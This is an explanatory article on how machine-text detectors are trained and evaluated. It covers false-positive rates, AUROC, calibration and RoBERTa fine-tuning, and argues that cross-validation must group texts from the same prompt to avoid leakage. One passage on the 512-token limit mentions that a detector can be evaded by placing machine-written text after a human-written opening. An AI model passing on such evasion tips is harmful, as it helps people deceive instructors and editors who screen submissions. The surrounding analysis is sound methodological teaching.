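# How reliable machine-text detectors are, and why their cross-validation must group texts by source

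## What machine-text detectors do and how their errors are counted

A machine-text detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It gives each text a score, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to have come from a language model than from a person. Machine text is text that a language model, called the generator, produced, and human text is text that a person wrote. Teachers run detectors on homework, and editors run them on submissions. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' tools wrongly flagged their work as AI, and who wonder what triggered the result. Developers, however, often report accuracies above 99%.

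Suppose an instructor runs a biology student's essay through a detector and gets a score of 0.98. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) starts with a similar result, "98% AI-generated", and lists what the number could be: an estimate of the probability that a model produced the essay, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a probability. None of these is the probability that the student cheated, because cheating involves a person and a rule. The instructor would have to get from "this resembles machine text" to "a model produced this", then to "this student used a model", and then to "the course forbids that use". Each step needs evidence or assumptions beyond the resemblance. The probability that the student cheated also depends on how many students in the class hand in machine text.

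The meaning of the 0.98 depends on the detector. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark of many detector types, uses the softmax output of a neural network as the score for its trained models. The network produces one raw number for "human" and one for "machine", and the softmax function converts them into two positive numbers that add up to one. The result looks like a probability, but the arithmetic does not ensure that 98 of every 100 texts scoring 0.98 are machine texts. Pangram (2026), a company that sells a detector, uses its score to express the degree of AI involvement in a text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), which documents a later version, classifies scores up to 0.25 as human, scores of 0.75 and above as AI, and scores in between as lighter or heavier AI assistance. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns that its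 percentages from trials with Pangram's product are outputs of the detector, and that nobody had independently established how much of each text was AI-generated.

Even a score of 0.98 can be evidence that a human wrote the text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that developers often adapt for classification. For each detector, they found the cut-off that best separated human from machine text in each of six genres. The RoBERTa detector's cut-offs ranged from 0.9693 for blogs to 0.9997 for excerpts from novels. With those cut-offs, a text scoring 0.98 would be classified as human in five of the six genres.

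### Fine-tuned and zero-shot detectors

To build a fine-tuned detector, a developer takes a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, adds a small output layer, and trains it on texts labelled "human" or "machine". Zero-shot detectors skip that training. They run the text through an existing language model, compute a statistic, and classify the text by whether the statistic falls above or below a cut-off. The statistic usually measures how predictable the text is to the model, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. *DivScore* (2025) lists several versions: the probability of the words, the rank of each word among the model's predictions, the way the text's probability changes under small edits, and a comparison of how predictable the text is to two closely related models. Zero-shot methods typically still use labelled texts for calibration, as *C-ReD* (2026) notes. Fine-tuned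 classifiers do exceptionally well when the training texts closely match the test texts, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026). Zero-shot detectors are weaker in specialised fields such as medicine and law, where human and machine text may both be hard for the underlying model to predict.

A newer option is to ask a general-purpose model to estimate how much of a text is AI-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compares prompted models with trained detectors, and treats a document as AI-written if the prompted model's estimate is half or more. The prompted frontier models produced few false alarms. Because they also apply a cut-off to a number, their errors are counted the same way as other detectors'.

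### Four outcomes and the rates they give

A detector gives each text a score, flags those above a threshold as machine text, and passes the rest as human. Each text is in fact either human or machine, so there are four possible outcomes. An invented test with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts can serve as an example.

| | Flagged as machine text | Passed as human text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
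| Human texts | 20 (false positives) | 980 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Machine texts | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that it flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Some papers call the TPR "recall" or "sensitivity", and many report its complement, the false-negative rate, which here is 10%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector gets right, (980 + 900) / 2,000, or 94%.

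Now keep the detector and the threshold, and change only the mix. With 1,900 human texts and 100 machine texts, a 2% FPR gives 38 false positives and a 90% TPR gives 90 true positives. The detector gets 1,862 + 90 texts right, and its accuracy rises to 97.6%. With 100 human texts and 1,900 machine texts, the same detector gets 98 + 1,710 right and its accuracy falls to 90.4%. The general formula, with *p* for the share of machine texts in the collection, is

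accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR).

TPR and FPR each use only one row of the table, so adding texts to the other row doesn't change them. Accuracy averages over both rows, weighted by how many human and machine texts the people who assembled the collection included. In the collection with 1,900 human texts, a detector that never flags anything would have 95% accuracy.

The two error rates can differ greatly. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test of the detector Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, an FPR of 0.02%. Among abstracts that a language model had rewritten, it passed 45.2% as fully human in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. With the FPR and the health-science figure, the accuracy would be 99.5% if one abstract in a hundred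 were AI-rewritten, even though nearly half of the rewritten abstracts would get through. If half of the abstracts were AI-rewritten, the accuracy would be about 77%. A reader who gets only the accuracy can't tell what share of the abstracts was rewritten or how many of those the detector missed.

TPR and FPR don't depend on the proportions of human and machine text, but they can change a good deal with the kind of text. For Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues report an FPR of 0.01% on biomedical research papers and 0.49% on poetry. These are the vendor's own measurements, and both rates are low, but the rate for poetry is about fifty times the rate for papers. An FPR therefore applies only to a particular detector, threshold and population of human texts, and headlines tend to omit the population.

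### Ranking without a threshold

The AUROC, a common measure that does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Suppose three human texts score 0.10, 0.40 and 0.97, and three machine texts score 0.60, 0.98 and 0.99. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine human–machine pairs (the exception is 0.60 against 0.97), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means that every machine text scores higher than every human text, and random scores would give 0.5. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies across the scale.

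AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when the cut-off no longer suits the texts and many verdicts are wrong. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT. On test answers from HC3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 96.8%. On ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with answers from people and from another model, Mistral-7B, its AUROC fell only to 0.974, but its accuracy fell to 79.7%. The accuracy probably fell because human texts scored higher, averaging 0.41 instead of 0.06, while machine texts still averaged above 0.99. Half the test texts were human, so if the cut-off was the usual 0.5, nearly all of the errors were false positives, and the detector flagged about four in ten of the human answers.

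### Training, validation and test data

Measuring any of these rates requires texts of known origin, and for a fine-tuned detector they should be texts that weren't used in training. Developers therefore divide their labelled texts into three parts. They use the training data to adjust the model's internal weights. They use the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or which version to keep. They leave the test data alone until the end and report the result on it. A validation result can't replace a test result, because the developer kept the version that did best on the validation texts, and some of that success is luck. Baidya and colleagues, for instance, put 36,968 of their HC3 texts into training and 9,242 into the test, a split of 80 to 20, and held out another 10% for validation.

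A single test set has an obvious weakness. It may happen to contain easy texts, or hard ones. Cross-validation deals with this by letting every text serve as test data once. In five-fold cross-validation of the 2,000 invented texts above, the developer deals them into five parts of 400, the folds. The procedure then runs like this:

1. Train a detector on folds 2, 3, 4 and 5, and use it to score the 400 texts in fold 1.
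2. Discard that detector, train a new one from the same starting point on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and score fold 2.
3. Do the same for folds 3, 4 and 5, so that five separately trained detectors have each scored the one fold missing from their training data.

Every text now has an out-of-fold score, meaning a score from a detector that was not trained on that text. If the accuracies on the five folds are 93, 95, 94, 96 and 92%, the average is 94%, and the spread shows roughly how much the result depends on which texts are in which fold. Any validation data must come from the four training folds, because a fold used to choose the detector is no longer a fair test of it.

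Because five detectors contributed to the figure, it describes the method of building them more than any one of them. Five-fold cross-validation also requires five rounds of training, so researchers often reserve it for models that take little compute to train. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) used five folds for a simple statistical classifier on up to 10,000 documents per label, but for a large fine-tuned model they held out one test set of 1,000 documents from each collection.

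### Sources, groups and siblings

In most detection datasets, the texts come in related groups. For example, one person and two language models might each answer the prompt "Should cities ban cars from their centres?", adding one human text and two machine texts to the dataset. The prompt is their source, which means the thing they derive from or share. The three answers form a group, and each is a sibling of the other two. They will probably all mention air quality, deliveries and parking, regardless of who or what wrote them. A source can also be an original document that several models rewrote, or an author who contributed several essays.

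Groups like this are common because they make for a fair comparison. If the human and machine texts answer the same questions, a detector can't succeed just by telling topics apart. Jabarian and Imas started with 1,992 human passages and had four generators each write a counterpart to every passage, which makes groups of five. HC3 pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same question. But Baidya and colleagues treated each HC3 answer as an independent text before they divided the data, on the grounds that a detector in real use receives isolated texts without the question. That is a good reason to score the answers one at a time, but a weaker reason to split them that way. The procedure they describe does not ensure that both answers to a question stay on the same side of the split. The human answer can end up in the training data and the ChatGPT answer in the test data, which can cause leakage,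 the passing of information from test data into training.

Published accuracy figures for detectors are high. Pangram advertises "99.98% accuracy" in detecting AI-generated text, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite a benchmark of scientific abstracts whose creators report more than 99.9%. Voznyuk and Grabovoy find such results hard to reconcile with the steady improvement of generators, which ought to have made detection harder. A detector described as "99.7% accurate" made three errors per thousand test texts, but an instructor with a new essay on a new prompt needs to know how well it will do on texts from sources that contributed nothing to the training data. Some vendors already measure this separately. Masrour and colleagues consider tests on held-out examples from the training datasets useful for understanding how well the model fits, but they distinguish these from tests on "completely held-out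 sources and domains", where a domain is a kind of writing or a topic area. Only the second kind of test directly measures accuracy on texts from new sources, like the instructor's essay.

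## How a RoBERTa-style detector is trained

To train a detector, a developer needs a collection of human text and a collection of machine text that differ as little as possible except in who or what wrote them. Most of the work goes into assembling the two collections. The training procedure has changed little since 2019.

### Collecting human text and making counterparts

The developer has to be sure that people wrote the human text. Developers usually do this by using text from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few people were writing with language models. For example, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted their peer reviews to ones from before ChatGPT in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. Using text written under supervision also works. In *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) used 5,745 essays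 that people had typed at the test centres of an English proficiency exam.

Next, the developer has a generator write a counterpart to each human text. Suppose one human essay draws on the writer's bicycle commute in Ghent to argue that cities should ban cars from their centres. How much of the essay the developer gives the generator determines what the two texts have in common.

With continuation, the generator gets the opening of a human text and writes the rest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its model GPT-2, describes researchers who had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article from its first one or two paragraphs. The human and machine versions share a topic, a tone and any names in the opening, but their content differs after that. If the developer forgets to cut the opening from the machine version, those human sentences are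 labeled as machine text.

With the same-prompt method, the generator is given only the question. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, built the HC3 collection by taking questions that people had already answered and entering them into ChatGPT's website. The human and machine answers share a subject and much of its vocabulary, but the machine answer lacks the human answer's specific details, such as Ghent and the bicycle.

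Rewriting keeps far more of the original because the generator sees the whole text. For student essays, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* used a prompt that asked for a similar essay, "maintaining the same meaning but rephrased". The rewrite keeps the order of the argument, details such as the commute, and probably some whole phrases. For news articles, the same study gave the generator only a one-sentence summary, so the generated article shares little with the original beyond the story.

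Summarizing and regenerating falls between these. One model reduces the text to bullet points, and another writes them up as prose. The facts and technical terms carry over, but the sentences are new. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) did this with Japanese grant abstracts in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*.

None of these methods is best for every purpose. The more the human and machine texts in a pair have in common, the less a detector can gain from telling topics apart, but a close rewrite also carries some of the human author's wording into the machine collection. The method also determines what kind of machine text the detector learns to recognise, since text generated from a student's prompt differs from a student's finished draft that a model has polished.

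### Matching lengths and cutting to 512 tokens

Generated texts differ from human ones in simple ways, such as length, that make detection too easy. In HC3's English part, ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words and the human answers 142. For medical questions the averages were 210 and 93, so a program that only counted words would have done fairly well. Zu and colleagues asked their generators for 100, 110 or 120 words, to match the length of the exam essays, and then added typos to an average of 3.5% of the words.

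Stock phrases also help a detector distinguish machine text from human text. Guo and colleagues removed every sentence containing such a phrase, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's text or "Hmm" in human text, and trained their RoBERTa detector again. Its F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell only from 99.82% to 99.79%, so the detector could evidently use many other differences between the two kinds of text.

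RoBERTa reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes at most 512 of them. By OpenAI's estimate, 100 tokens are about 70 English words, so the limit is roughly 360 words. The software cuts off the rest, so a detector judges a 1,500-word essay by about its first quarter. As Shen and colleagues point out, someone could evade such a detector by putting the machine-written part after a human-written opening. Detectors are also less accurate on very short texts. OpenAI's detector needed about 100 tokens to exceed 90% accuracy, and it did better on short texts when the training texts varied in length.

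### What RoBERTa brings from pretraining

The developer starts with a network already pretrained on a large amount of text. In pretraining, the software hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the network learns to predict them from the words on both sides. Predicting them well requires knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and register, as well as a fair number of facts. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports 160 gigabytes of pretraining text. *Accenture at CheckThat! 2020* (2020), which describes a fact-checking system built on RoBERTa, lists books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages among the sources.

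A pretrained model already has part of what a detector needs before it is trained on any labelled examples. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a pretrained model's internal representations without changing the model. The probe matched or beat Binoculars, a well-known zero-shot detector, in 18 of 20 settings.

Reading text in both directions also seems to help. OpenAI got consistently higher accuracy from fine-tuning RoBERTa than from fine-tuning a GPT-2 of equal capacity, although GPT-2 had written the machine texts. More recently, *DistilBERT AI-Text Detector*, by the developer rasbt, reported a best validation accuracy of 99.74% for a small bidirectional model. rasbt's *GPT-2 Fixed-Position AI-Text Detector* gives 96.26% for GPT-2 on the same dataset.

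### The added layer, the loss and the updates

RoBERTa puts a marker in front of every text and turns each token, including the marker, into a list of numbers. Because the network lets tokens exchange information, the marker's list, *h*, can represent the whole text. In the base model *h* has 768 numbers. The developer adds a linear layer that computes two weighted sums of them, one per label:

*z*<sub>human</sub> = *w*<sub>human</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>human</sub>

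*z*<sub>machine</sub> = *w*<sub>machine</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>machine</sub>

The softmax function turns these into the detector's score, *p*:

*p* = exp(*z*<sub>machine</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>human</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>machine</sub>))

Training then looks for weights that make the cross-entropy loss small. With *y* = 1 for a machine text and *y* = 0 for a human text, the loss over *N* texts is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

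A machine text that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One that scores 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one that scores 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

The software processes the training texts in small batches. After each batch, it calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the AdamW algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. AdamW adapts each weight's step size to its recent history and also pulls weights slightly towards zero. In full fine-tuning, it updates both the new layer's 1,538 weights and the network's other 125 million.

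Koshiba and Ida-Kimura used typical settings of three epochs (passes through the training data), a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. The learning rate scales how much each update changes the network's weights, and it has to be small because large changes would overwrite what the network learned in pretraining. Shen and colleagues used the same rate and number of epochs for RoBERTa-base, with batches of 32. Guo and colleagues trained for one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zu and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation and used four or five epochs. With 9,745 training essays in batches of 16, each epoch took 610 updates.

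More epochs nearly always lower the loss on the training texts, but at some point the detector stops improving on other texts and may get worse. The standard remedy is early stopping, in which the developer measures the loss on the validation texts after each epoch, stops when it has not improved for an epoch or two, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. This depends on the validation texts coming from different sources than the training texts. If they share sources, a detector that memorises sources will keep improving on the validation texts, and the developer will see no reason to stop.

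### Why the network can store topics as well as style

RoBERTa-base has nearly 13,000 weights for every essay in Zu and colleagues' training set, which gives it ample capacity to learn details of individual essays. The loss formula doesn't favour style over other clues. If the only training essay that mentions Ghent has a human label, the network can lower its loss by linking Ghent with "human", just as it can by learning a real difference in sentence rhythm. Pairing texts on the same topic doesn't prevent this, because one text can still contain details that the other lacks.

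Sometimes even the broad topic of a question predicts the label. In HC3, ChatGPT wrote about 25% of the answers to questions from Reddit (16,660, compared with 51,336 by humans) and 75% of the answers to a set of general-knowledge questions (3,561, compared with 1,187 by humans). A detector trained on all of these answers could do better than chance just by recognising the kind of question. Baidya and colleagues removed this imbalance by keeping one human and one ChatGPT answer per question.

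### Why scores pile up near 0 and 1

The score is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the gap *z*<sub>machine</sub> − *z*<sub>human</sub>. A gap of 4 gives a score of 0.982, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. For a machine text the loss is log(1 + exp(−*d*)), which keeps shrinking however large the gap gets. A network this size soon classifies almost all of its training texts correctly. Widening the gaps is then an easy way to lower the loss further, and it pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura found few scores in between when they ran their classifier on new abstracts.

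Extreme scores are fine if a detector is calibrated, meaning it is right as often as its scores imply. Fine-tuned RoBERTa can come close to this. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.002 to 0.033 on four subsets of the DetectRL benchmark. The errors were probably this small because the detector was almost always right, which justified near-certain scores. However, Shen and colleagues found that on unfamiliar domains, 99.4% of scores were within 0.05 of 0 or 1, but only 69% of those verdicts were correct.

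Even a calibrated score depends on the proportion of machine text in the calibration data. Suppose a detector is calibrated on data that are half machine text, and an instructor uses it in a class where 5% of essays are machine text. In the balanced data, a score of 0.98 means the odds are 49 to 1 that a text is machine-written. In the class, human essays outnumber machine essays 19 to 1, so the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%.

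Developers can soften the scores. rasbt divides both *z* values by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 3, a gap of 10 gives a score of 0.966 instead of 0.99995. Texts keep the same order and stay on the same side of 0.5, so the detector makes the same mistakes with less extreme scores. SuperAnnotate's *AI Detector*, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, uses label smoothing, which replaces the training targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values. It still classified only 73.1% of human texts correctly on a subset of RAID, a benchmark that includes texts altered to evade detection.

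### The detectors of 2019 and 2023

OpenAI released its detector in 2019 along with the largest version of GPT-2. The company fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText, the web pages used to train GPT-2, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. That figure depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its words. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a detector on text for which GPT-2 had picked each token from the 40 most likely candidates. The detector was about 99% accurate on other text generated this way, but close to 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when GPT-2 could pick any token. Detectors trained on output from small versions of GPT-2 also did poorly on output from larger ones. OpenAI considered 95% too low for the detector to be used on its own, and the Hugging Face team that wrote the detector's model card strongly advises against using it to accuse students of submitting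 ChatGPT's work.

Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a detector for ChatGPT text, as OpenAI had for GPT-2. Their HC3 dataset has 58,546 human and 26,903 ChatGPT answers to 24,322 English questions. The detector's F1 score was 99.82% on whole answers but only 81.89% on single sentences. Training on single sentences raised the single-sentence score to 98.43%. They trained the version released as Hello-SimpleAI on all of HC3 and held nothing out, so any test of that version on HC3 uses its own training data.

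Researchers still download these detectors as baselines, but they are weak. One was trained on text from GPT-2 and the other on text from the first ChatGPT, and people no longer use either model to write essays. On four recent benchmarks, Shen and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.73 (0.5 is chance) for OpenAI's detector. A new method may beat it because of newer training texts rather than a better design. A fairer baseline is RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same texts as the new method.

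### One detector or one per generator

If detectors are this sensitive to the generator, it might make sense to train one for each. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* tested this with ten datasets of human writing and text from 21 generators, about 2.9 billion tokens in all. The researchers replaced RoBERTa with larger language models and trained only the added layer to label every token. Their best general detector, trained on text from all the generators, labelled 99.6% of test tokens correctly.

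They then trained 20 models to recognise their own output, added a detector for the one proprietary generator, and counted a text as human only if none of the 21 claimed it. This ensemble classified just 71.3% of texts correctly. A version with one detector per family of generators, six in all, reached 80.6%, and an existing open detector 88.0%. (The 99.6% counts tokens and the other figures count texts, so the comparison is rough.)

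The rule for combining verdicts was the weak point. The 21-detector ensemble caught 98.8% of machine texts, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of human texts passed, was only 68.7%, which implies an FPR of about 61%. Every extra detector adds another chance of a false alarm, so if the detectors erred independently, an FPR of 4.4% each would be enough to produce this. The specialists' task was also harder than the general detector's, since each had to reject other models' texts as well as human ones.

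Zu and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa on human and GPT-3.5 essays and another on human and GPT-4 essays, then averaged the two scores and flagged essays whose average was above 0.5. For comparison, they trained a third on essays from both generators. The table gives the errors per 1,000 test essays of each kind.

| Detector | Human essays flagged | GPT-3.5 essays missed | GPT-4 essays missed |
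|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 84 |
| Trained on GPT-4 | 3 | 192 | 0 |
| Trained on both | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the first two | 1 | 7 | 7 |

When the generator was unfamiliar, the detectors missed many more essays but produced no more false positives. Averaging gave the fewest false positives because one detector's mistaken flag was no longer enough to flag an essay, though with counts this small, the difference between one and four could be luck. All of these figures are for familiar essay questions, because Zu and colleagues drew the test essays at random from the same 20 writing tasks as the training essays. Each detector had already trained on hundreds of answers to every question in the test.

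## Why a random split leaks when texts share a source

Zu and colleagues' detectors had low error rates on familiar questions and generators. They may have learned how machine text differs from human text in general, or they may have learned a great deal about 20 exam questions. A random split can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Style, content and siblings

Suppose a detector turns each text into a list of numbers, *x*. A simple model of text *i* in group *g* is

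*x*<sub>gi</sub> = *y*<sub>gi</sub> *a* + *c*<sub>g</sub> + *e*<sub>gi</sub>.

Here *y* is +1 for a machine text and −1 for a human text, and *a* is style, the difference between machine and human text that stays the same across sources. All siblings share the content, *c*. For answers to the question about banning cars, *c* would cover air quality, deliveries and parking. Anything specific to one text, such as the commute in Ghent, goes into *e*. This simplifies real texts, where style probably varies with the topic.

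A detector that has learned *a* will work on texts from any source. Knowing *c* for the training groups helps only if the detector meets those groups again, and in random cross-validation it usually does. With *k* folds, each sibling of a test text lands in the test text's own fold with probability 1/*k*, and otherwise in the training data. A group of *m* texts gives the test text *m* − 1 siblings, so

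P(at least one sibling in training) = 1 − (1/*k*)<sup>*m*−1</sup>.

With five folds, the chance that a held-out text has at least one sibling in training is 80% for pairs, 96% for groups of three and 99.8% for groups of five. The formula treats the texts' fold assignments as independent, which is very nearly true when there are many groups. More folds increase the chance, and with ten folds it is 90% for pairs. A single random split with 80% of the texts in training gives the same figures as five folds.

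### A classifier that copies labels

Imagine a classifier that knows nothing about style. It recognises the source of a test text, looks up the labels of any siblings in its training data, and copies the label that most of them have. If the siblings tie, or if it has seen none, it tosses a coin. On texts from new sources this classifier is right half the time. Grouped folds report exactly that, because they never put siblings on both sides of the split. With five random folds, the result depends on how the labels fall within groups:

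| Texts in each group | Human texts right | Machine texts right | All texts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the same label | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One human, one machine | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One human, two machine | 2% | 50% | 34% |
| One human, four machine | 0.1% | 95% | 76% |
| Three human, one machine | 84% | 0.4% | 63% |
| Any of these, with grouped folds | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When three siblings share a label, the classifier is right in the 96% of cases where it has seen a sibling and in half of the other 4%, so its accuracy is 98%. Groups like this arise when a dataset has several completions of one prompt and no human answer to it, or when a developer cuts a long document into chunks. In a human–machine pair, a text's only sibling has the opposite label. The classifier is wrong in the 80% of cases where it has seen that sibling and guesses in the other 20%, so its accuracy is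 10%.

When a source has one human text and two machine texts, both siblings of the human text are machine texts, so the classifier labels the human text correctly only if neither sibling is in the training set and its random guess is right. A machine text has one sibling of each kind. In 64% of cases both are in the training set, and the classifier guesses at random. In 16% only the machine sibling is in the training set, and the classifier is right. In another 16% only the human sibling is, and the classifier is wrong. In the remaining 4% neither is, and it guesses at random. Overall, it labels 50% of machine texts correctly.

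The last two mixtures resemble real collections. Jabarian and Imas match each human passage with four machine counterparts. On groups like these, the copying classifier would catch 95% of the machine texts but also flag nearly every human one. HC3's Reddit questions have about three human answers for each ChatGPT answer, so the classifier would miss almost all the machine text there.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, write that leakage usually inflates performance. Human–machine pairs can be an exception, because the content of a training text is tied to one label and the same content then appears in the test data with the other label.

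The two effects can also cancel. Suppose both texts have the same label in a share *s* of pairs and different labels in the rest. With five random folds, the copying classifier's accuracy is 0.8*s* + 0.1, which ranges from 10% to 90%. At *s* = 0.5 it is 50%, the same as with grouped folds, even though the training set contains a sibling for four in five test texts.

### How an opposite-label sibling could help a real detector

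Published detectors trained on paired texts score far above 50%, so they can't be relying mainly on labels copied from siblings (texts from the same source). A sibling with the opposite label could raise or lower their scores, and it is less clear which happens.

Suppose each text in the model is a single number. Style, *a*, shifts that number up or down by 1, depending on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Content varies between sources with a standard deviation of 3, and noise varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. A detector with the correct value of *a* but no training texts from the source can only check whether the number is above or below zero. It is right just 63% of the time, because differences in content are usually larger than the shift from style.

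Now suppose the detector is tested on a machine text after training on its human counterpart. Human style contributes −1 to a text's number, so the detector can add 1 to the counterpart's number to get a good estimate of the content the two texts share. Subtracting that estimate from the test text's number leaves the test text's style and a little noise from each text, and the detector is now right 92% of the time. With five random folds, the training data contains the counterpart of 80% of test texts, so the detector's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 63%, or about 86%. On new sources it would still get 63%. The copying classifier scored 10% on pairs of the same kind.

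Both calculations are about idealised classifiers. A fine-tuned RoBERTa spreads whatever it retains of a text's siblings across its weights instead of looking them up. Training it on one human essay about car bans lowers the machine-text score of that essay and probably of others with similar content. If the essay's only sibling is its machine counterpart, this should pull the counterpart towards "human", much as copying the essay's label would.

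When the training data contain many human and machine answers to the same question, the topic appears under both labels, so the network can't lower its loss by linking the topic to one of them. But it can still learn how people and machines word their answers to that question differently. For example, the machine answers about car bans might all mention "urban air quality" while students complain about smog. That difference helps the detector classify other answers to the same question, but may be useless for an essay about school uniforms. A detector could learn many such differences from exam essays like Zu and colleagues', so I expect a random split to overstate its accuracy on new questions.

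Measurements from another field support the point about large mixed groups. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) used smartphone sensor data from 30 people to train a classifier to recognise six activities: sitting, standing, lying down, walking, climbing stairs and descending them. Everyone did all six, so recognising the person gave no clue to the activity. With a random split of the records, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When the test people were absent from the training data, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30 people and 30 folds. The classifier had presumably learned how particular people walk and sit. It was a random forest trained on motion data, so the gap could be a very different size for text.

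### Below-chance results with paired data

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a well-known benchmark for language models, contains a text version of the pair problem. Its WNLI task asks whether one sentence follows from another that has an ambiguous pronoun. For example, "Beth had won the bet" follows from "Ann paid Beth because she had won the bet", but not from "Ann collected from Beth because she had won the bet". A sentence like "Beth had won the bet" sometimes appears in both the training and development sets, with opposite answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that memorises the training examples will get the corresponding development examples wrong.

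The clearest demonstration would be a model that scores well below half, but the available example is weak. Hugging Face's *bert-base-cased-finetuned-wnli*, a version of the language model BERT trained on this task, has a listed accuracy of 46.5%, or 33 correct answers out of 71. Coin tosses would average 35.5.

Brain-imaging researchers have studied below-chance scores more closely. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) works through an experiment that measures two conditions, A and B, once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The conditions have no effect, but the first measurement in every run is 10 and the second is 20. A and B both average 15, so an ordinary statistical test correctly finds no difference.

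Cross-validation that holds out one run at a time gets every answer wrong. If A came first in the held-out run, it came first once and second twice in the other three, so A averages 16.7 in those runs and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that high numbers indicate A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so it misclassifies both.

The folds here keep whole runs together, so grouping alone doesn't rule out below-chance results. These results occur because the researcher balanced the order across the whole dataset, so removing one run leaves the remaining runs unbalanced in the opposite direction. Görgen and colleagues fix this by holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, which gives 50% accuracy every time. They also list a related mistake, putting patients and their matched controls in different parts of the split. This applies directly to detectors, because a human text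 and its machine counterpart are matched in the same way.

In a text dataset, length could have the same effect as order if the machine text is longer in exactly half of the pairs. But with hundreds of pairs in each fold, the training and test sets would each have nearly equal numbers of pairs where the machine text is longer and pairs where the human text is longer, so a classifier relying on length would score only slightly below 50%.

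Scores can fall below chance even without siblings. Görgen and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Kohavi about a classifier that always predicts the more common training label. When one text is held out of a balanced dataset for testing, the other label becomes the majority in training, so the classifier is always wrong and scores 0%. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows the opposite effect, in which a dummy predictor ranks the test items perfectly by returning the negative of the average training label. The effect weakens with larger test sets but doesn't vanish. Keeping each human–machine pair in the same fold removes it, because each fold then takes equal numbers of both labels out of training.

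Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on an experiment's design as on its data. A detector's developer could replace each text with an identifier for its prompt, then run the usual cross-validation. The classifier could then use only the labels of siblings, the other texts from the same prompt, so with balanced labels any clear departure from 50% would show that the split leaks information. This check would reveal leakage from copying siblings' labels but not from comparing their wording, since the identifiers contain no wording.

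### What each split estimates

Both kinds of split give an average error on texts the detector hasn't trained on. They differ in where those texts come from:

- random split: average error on a new text, given that its source is already in the training data;
- grouped split: average error on a new text from a new source.

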